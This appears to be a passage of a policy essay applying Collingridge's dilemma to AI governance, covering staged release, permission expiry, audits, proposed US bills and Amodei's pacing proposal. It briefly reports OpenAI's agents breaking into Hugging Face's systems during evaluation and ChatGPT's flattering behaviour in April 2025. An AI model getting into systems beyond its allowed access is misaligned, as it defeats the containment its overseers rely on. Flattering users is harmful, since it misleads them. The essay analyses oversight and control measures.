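David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

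Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and looking for mistakes from the start instead of waiting for them to become obvious. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

The pandemic cases fit the dilemma only partly, because officials often knew about the weakness beforehand. Criminals had beaten the tax authority's identity questions in 2015, five years before the emergency. AI fits the dilemma better. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, and the problem became clear only after a weekend of real use.

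A small release can provide information that waiting can't. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a system has a flaw that only use will reveal. Releasing it to everyone in the first period is worth 4, and waiting first is worth 0. Releasing it to a tenth of users in the first period, then to everyone in the second if it works, is worth 5.8, because the small group gives the same warning while exposing only a tenth as many people to the possible flaw.

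This works only if the small group is large enough to reveal the flaw, and the vaccine trials were too small to reveal the clotting disorder. It is also a poor way to discover crime, because an identity thief has little reason to attack a pilot scheme with 1,000 claimants. A state that tried one might see almost no fraud and conclude that its checks were good.

### Making permissions expire

Five practices from the pandemic record follow Collingridge's advice. Expiry dates, stricter renewals, rechecking old approvals and keeping the old procedure available make it easier to correct problems later, and attack testing finds flaws sooner.

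Automatic expiry worked for video-witnessed wills in England, which few people relied on. It failed repeatedly for remote prescribing in the US, where the DEA had no replacement ready. An expiry date makes officials review a measure, but it doesn't ensure that they have a replacement ready.

AI companies and their customers could use expiry dates without waiting for a law. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay invoices could make the permission expire after 90 days unless a manager renews it. Once the people who used to pay the invoices have left, though, the manager will have little choice but to renew it, as DEA found with its waiver.

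A renewal is also a chance to require more safeguards. DHS let employers keep checking work documents by video, but only with a live call and a database check. DEA renewed its waiver four times without adding a prescription check, although it had already written one for veterans.

The closest AI equivalent is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to more people only after it passes the next set of tests. The developer usually sets and marks the tests itself. Outsiders need time with a model before each stage to have any influence, and companies have resisted giving them much. A draft US executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. After industry objections, President Trump signed a version with 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order's terms became looser before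 the first review took place, whereas DHS made its terms stricter when it replaced a temporary measure.

### Rechecking what has already passed

Governments did worst at rechecking. Some states never applied their new identity checks to old unemployment claims, and DHS could order employers to re-inspect documents but could not tell whether they had done so.

For AI, rechecking means testing models already in use whenever researchers discover a new kind of attack. A draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have had outside evaluators periodically assess a developer and its most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post relaying Politico's reporting. Periodic tests are better than a single test at launch, because a model that was safe at launch may be vulnerable to attacks discovered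 later. But they help much less with models whose weights people have already downloaded.

Rechecking the decisions a faulty model made is also worthwhile. An employer that discovers a flaw in its recruitment software can reconsider the applicants it rejected only if it recorded which version of the software scored each one. Keeping that record from the start takes almost no effort, and nobody can recreate it later.

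A rushed system is easier to slow down or end when the old procedure is still available. English families could still sign wills in front of witnesses, so they had another option when video witnessing ended. Freelancers had no earlier benefit to fall back on, which made it harder for states to slow down and check claims.

A hospital could keep its doctors' skills up by having them do one examination in five without AI help. If the AI is useful, those patients get a slightly worse examination, and the hospital would have to justify that to them. In return, if the system fails or turns out to be biased, the hospital can switch it off without cancelling appointments.

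### Inviting attacks before criminals do

One researcher proved that German video identification was weak by defeating six services, so officials didn't have to wait for a wave of thefts to find out. Within days, they banned the method from the national health network. Germany already had detailed technical rules for video identification in banking, so his test also showed that inspecting procedures can't replace trying to break in.

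The main new arrangement for AI leans towards inspection. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

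The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is due to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of this year. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that one purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in this way in July.

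Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has tested anything. The deadlines will be more useful if each company also publishes what its auditor may examine and whether the auditor may try to break in.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Under Anthropic's draft law, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. An evaluator paid this way would still want the developer to hire it again. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards, because voluntary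 transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Government testers would not depend on developers for contracts, but they could come under political pressure.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills proposed in Congress that would require outside testing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

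| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence, with approval needed before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on the pace of development, and liability for harm to outsiders |

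The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Unlike the company that pays only 5 of the 25, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a reason to withdraw a faulty system.

The draft's weakness is its timetable. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, developers would have until July 2028, and several new generations of models could be released before then. However, the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. This order is sensible because a regulator can use a blunt power to halt models while it is still writing detailed standards. American states had no similar power over suspicious unemployment claims, because they had to pay if they couldn't settle a question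 within a week.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Delaying a public release does not limit how a company uses a model in its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal limit on such use. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier.

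Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. The wait also gives testers time to find flaws before the model passes them on to its successor.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to calculate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

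Keeping the old channel open makes the safeguard easier for companies to accept, but it also means the safeguard slows them down very little. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the shorter case and only 2.1 in the longer one. These figures depend on a model whose makers expect AI progress to become very fast, and other assumptions would change them.

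Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Fourteen days is too short to catch a problem that takes eleven months to notice. But it could be long enough to run a fixed set of attacks on every new model, if the company decides in advance what the testers will do and what result would extend the wait.

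Testing a dangerous model means running it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being evaluated. Containment for the test therefore has to be ready before the waiting period begins.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. Much as Operation Warp Speed did with its trials, Anthropic kept the check and accepted a later date.

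### Would strict rules mostly help the largest companies?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its lead, and in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected the company's proposals to revive that charge. The worry is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend 20%.

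Congress can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most advanced models, which small companies already can't afford to train. That is the stated aim of all three bills. Small companies would still be affected if they build products on those models and the models are released later or cost more.

Large companies can also gain from weak rules. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*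 that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that by the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The criticism had apparently had some effect. Telehealth companies similarly supported a permanent prescribing rule and welcomed the removal of its strictest limits. A regulator worried about capture should therefore pay at least as much attention to the clauses an industry wants removed as to the rules it says it supports.

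A useful test is whether a company already follows the rule it recommends for everyone. Anthropic passes only in part, because it waits 14 days but proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, a gap Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. It can reply that it wants a law because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't.

### Would China simply overtake?

The Trump administration's 2025 action plan described AI as a race for global dominance, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* identifies China as the main rival. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, there could be less safety and less American influence over how AI develops. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason.

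The size of the American lead limits what the US can do alone. In hacking tests this year, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated would use up between three-fifths and all of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. The US could accept that delay with a seven-month lead, but probably not with a four-month one. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies may have stronger models that they have not published.

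According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. Better protection against theft also helps on both counts, since a company that rushes and has its model stolen loses its lead anyway.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this underestimates the problem. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume cautiously if China refused. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. The US could act alone if a few months of testing were enough, but it could only get ten years through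 an agreement with China.

An agreement would need verification, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose tracking advanced chips from the factory onwards, licensing their use and capping the computing power used to train any one model. Chips are easier to count than software. But they acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready, and a fixed cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train better models with less computing power. An international body would have to keep lowering the cap, and every member would have to accept each renewal on stricter terms.

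### What does delay cost?

Delaying deployment can lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, someone will die because a treatment arrived 126 days late. The people who would benefit from earlier deployment can't lobby for themselves, because nobody knows yet who they are.

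The harm a safeguard does therefore depends on what it delays. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using its new model to build a better one, but hospitals and drug researchers could still use the new model in the meantime. They would lose only some of the benefit of later models, which would arrive somewhat later. A licence that held up every release for 90 days would harm them more because it would delay the new model too, so regulators would need a faster route for urgent medical uses.

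The harm from delay also differs greatly between deployments. A state that took three extra months to pay unemployment benefits in 2020 would have left people unable to pay their rent. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, users already had a version that worked, so they would have lost very little if the company had held the update back for two weeks to test it for flattery.
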